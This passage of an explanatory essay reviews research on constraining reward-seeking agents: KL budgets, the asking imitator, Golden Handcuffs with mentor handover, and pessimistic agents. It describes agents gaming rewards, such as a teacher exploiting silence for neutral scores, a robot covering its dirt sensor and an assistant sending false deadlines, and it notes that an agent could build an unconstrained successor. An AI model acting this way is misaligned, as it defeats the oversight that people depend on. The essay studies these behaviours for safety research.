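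A fixed penalty per token didn't work. Once the agent found a strategy that scored well, the reward swamped the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. They therefore gave it a KL budget for the whole conversation, 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. (They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.)

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies each received a neutral score of 0.5. Silence takes few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these scores in one conversation. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base policy also expected more silence, so continuing used almost none. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher tried the same thing and partly succeeded.

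A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something that happens in one conversation in 22,000 into something that happens every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent's behavior had probably moved further from that of the people who wrote the data than from that of the model that imitates them.

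They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same budget, the average divergence per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. Developers who watch only the divergence per token could therefore miss the change. The researchers recommend watching the total divergence.

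The experiment supports one part of the theory, that with little penalty an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour its demonstrators wouldn't show. It doesn't test whether the plans that earn the most reward are usually simple, which the theorem also requires, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The teacher's resulting behaviour was also rude rather than disastrous, and it came from one model with a deliberately crude reward.

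### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

An ordinary KL penalty amounts to the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do", but the imitator can't identify everything the demonstrator wouldn't do. Cohen and colleagues propose the rule "don't do anything I mightn't do". They replace the base policy with the asking imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns it.

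If the true model of the employee is among the leading models, the lowest probability is never higher than hers. Dividing by a smaller number makes the KL divergence larger, so

D(agent‖asking imitator) ≥ D(agent‖employee).

An agent that stays within 20 nats of the asking imitator is therefore also within 20 nats of the employee. Choosing the false deadline with certainty uses 3.9 nats each time, so the assistant could do it about five times instead of an unlimited number of times. If the employee would never send a false deadline, the assistant can't either. The Welsh email no longer helps it, because the true model of her still rules out false deadlines in Welsh.

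When the leading models disagree too much, the agent must be able to decline to act, ideally leaving the choice to the demonstrator. The guarantee also has the same weaknesses as the asking imitator's, including the assumption that one of the models is exactly right. Nobody has tested the method because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it. Several networks could stand in for the leading models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

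Commenters on the paper also objected that we may be able to judge reward in situations where we can't judge behaviour. We can confidently reward a cure for malaria even if the research behind it includes many steps that no person would think of taking. A rule that keeps an agent near human behaviour would block those steps, so it would stop working when people wanted something they couldn't do themselves. Another commenter replied that if we can use past rewards to judge reward in a new situation, we can probably also say what normal behaviour would look like there.

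The objection seems right about ability, and Cohen and colleagues expect their method to give only "decently-superhuman performance". But we can be sure that a cure is good without knowing which ways of reaching it are acceptable. A reward for curing malaria that leaves out how test patients are treated has the same fault as a reward for revenue that leaves out honesty.

### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the base policy and instead change what the agent believes about reward. The agent's real rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but it also considers worlds in which a reward can be as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

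Suppose L is 99, and the cleaning robot earns 0.8 a step by cleaning. Covering its dirt sensor might bring 1 a step. If the robot thinks there is a probability p that covering the sensor leads to −99 forever, the plan is worth at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−99) = 1 − 100p.

This is below 0.8 when p exceeds 0.2%, so even a slight suspicion of disaster keeps the robot cleaning. Without the handcuffs, a robot with 1,001 steps left would have tested the sensor even if it was 99% sure that only clean floors counted.

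The agent also has one or more trusted *mentors*, who may be people or other AI systems. At each step it does the following:

1. It works out the expected value of its best plan, as an average of future rewards in which earlier rewards count for more. If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. Otherwise, with a small probability, it hands over to a randomly chosen mentor for a number of steps, so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The probability is t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.
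3. If neither happens, it takes the first action of its best plan.

With L = 99, a 2% chance of a permanent reward of −99 lowers the value to 1 − 100 · 0.02 = −1, even if everything else is perfect, so a mentor takes over.

#### Why new events look dangerous

The agent uses the universal prior, which includes worlds that behave normally until some event and then give a reward of −L forever. If the event has never happened, the agent's experience provides no evidence against such a world, and the simpler the event, the more weight the world has. Ebtekar and Cohen rely on the same kind of program that made the KL penalty fail. The penalty failed because the imitator couldn't rule out strange behaviour after a new event, which a reward-seeking agent could exploit. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the agent can't rule out a terrible loss after a new event, so it has a reason to avoid causing the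 event. The dogmatic prior's "hell" also deterred the agent with a possible loss, but it protected an arbitrary habit.

The safety theorem says that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event E, and C is a constant, then the agent's own planning never causes E before a mentor has caused it. The designers don't need to know what E is. If a simple program could recognise "an action has just been taken that wipes the client database", and no mentor ever takes such an action, the agent won't either.

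Once mentors have caused an event E often enough, the agent may cause it too. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, E must happen at least 36 times before the agent's own planning can cause it.

A large L means more work for the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the expected number of steps at which the value falls to −1 or lower is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where γ is the discount factor and w is the starting weight of the true world. The table uses γ = 0.9 and a world that takes 20 bits to describe.

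| L | Chance of permanent −L that always triggers a mentor | Largest K(E) + C covered | Most safety handovers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2% | 6.6 bits | 14,000 |
| 9,999 | 0.02% | 13.3 bits | 1.4 million |
| 999,999 | 0.0002% | 19.9 bits | 139 million |

Hardly any program that recognises a real catastrophe fits into 20 bits, even without C. For a total of 100 bits, L would have to be about 10³⁰. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a smaller L may work in practice, but nobody has tested this.

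#### Doing as well as the mentors

The agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor, at least in the long run. Its *regret*, measured here as the number of steps from which it can expect to do noticeably worse than the best mentor, grows no faster than about T^(2/3+ε) over T steps, for any small positive ε. Leaving out ε and constant factors, that limit is 10,000 steps in the first million and one million in the first billion, so the share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

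However, the constant factors are huge. With one mentor, L = 99 and the same 20-bit world, the bound on the agent's total squared shortfall is uninformative for about the first 10¹⁷ steps. It still improves on an asymptotic guarantee because it shows how performance depends on L and on the world's complexity.

The agent can also do better than its mentors, since it plans for reward on most steps. But the restriction applies to good surprises as well as bad ones. If a simple program can recognise an achievement beyond every mentor, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, a large enough L stops the agent from reaching it. More adventurous mentors would help only if somebody could show they were safe.

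Ebtekar and Cohen list other limits. No computer can run the agent. The mentors must never cause the bad event themselves, even when they take over halfway through something the agent started. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

#### An earlier pessimist

The design simplifies the one in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief, for example 95%. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty's.) It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Suppose one of the kept models assigns a reward of 1 to covering the sensor and another assigns 0, while both assign 0.8 to cleaning.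 The robot cleans, because the worst case is 0.8 for cleaning and 0 for covering the sensor, even if the second model has only a small share of the weight.

This agent asks its mentor for help when the mentor's way of acting looks likely to earn more than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of it asking for help goes to zero. They also proved that, with β close enough to 1, it probably never causes a given kind of event for the first time. They gave no rate for the improvement and considered only one mentor. Their safety guarantee also gets weaker as the true world gets more complex, unlike the Golden Handcuffs guarantee.

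Both agents risk being too cautious to be useful. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests making an agent pessimistic about chosen questions only. An agent given examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying, while staying neutral about far-fetched questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Designers would then have to name the dangers they worry about, so they would lose some protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

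### What each method needs from people

The methods make different assumptions about unfamiliar situations, and they need different people to be available.

| Method | What it assumes about an unfamiliar situation | Who must be available |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The base policy still gives harmful actions a low probability | Nobody, once the examples exist |
| KL penalty with an ordinary imitator | The imitator can still rule out what the demonstrator wouldn't do | Nobody, once the examples exist |
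| KL penalty with the asking imitator | At least one leading model is right about the demonstrator | The demonstrator, ideally, less and less often |
| Pessimistic agent of 2020 | The worst plausible world may be the real one | One mentor, less and less often |
| Golden Handcuffs | Any simple new event may bring a permanent loss | A mentor who can take over at any step |

The first two methods are the easiest to use and the most vulnerable to a bad base policy, but a KL budget is more vulnerable than a quantilizer. If the imitator gives a probability of one in 10³⁰ to maximising revenue after the first Welsh email, an assistant with a budget of 69 nats could do so with certainty. A quantilizer that chooses among whole courses of action with q = 0.01 would do so with probability at most one in 10²⁸. This is because a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single course of action can become,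 whereas a KL budget limits only an average, and an agent can use all of it on one switch.

The last three methods need somebody who knows what to do when the agent doesn't. Golden Handcuffs requires a little less of that person than methods in which an overseer blocks bad actions, because a mentor only has to know one safe action and needn't recognise every dangerous one. But the mentor must often be available immediately. On the schedule above, with γ = 0.9, mentors would still be choosing about a fifth of the actions around step one million and about 3% around step one billion, not counting safety handovers.

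No person could act as mentor to an assistant that acts many times a second, so the mentor would probably have to be another AI system. An imitator of a careful person is an obvious candidate. It would take over mainly in situations that are new to the agent. If those situations were also new to the imitator, it would have few examples to copy when its choice mattered most.
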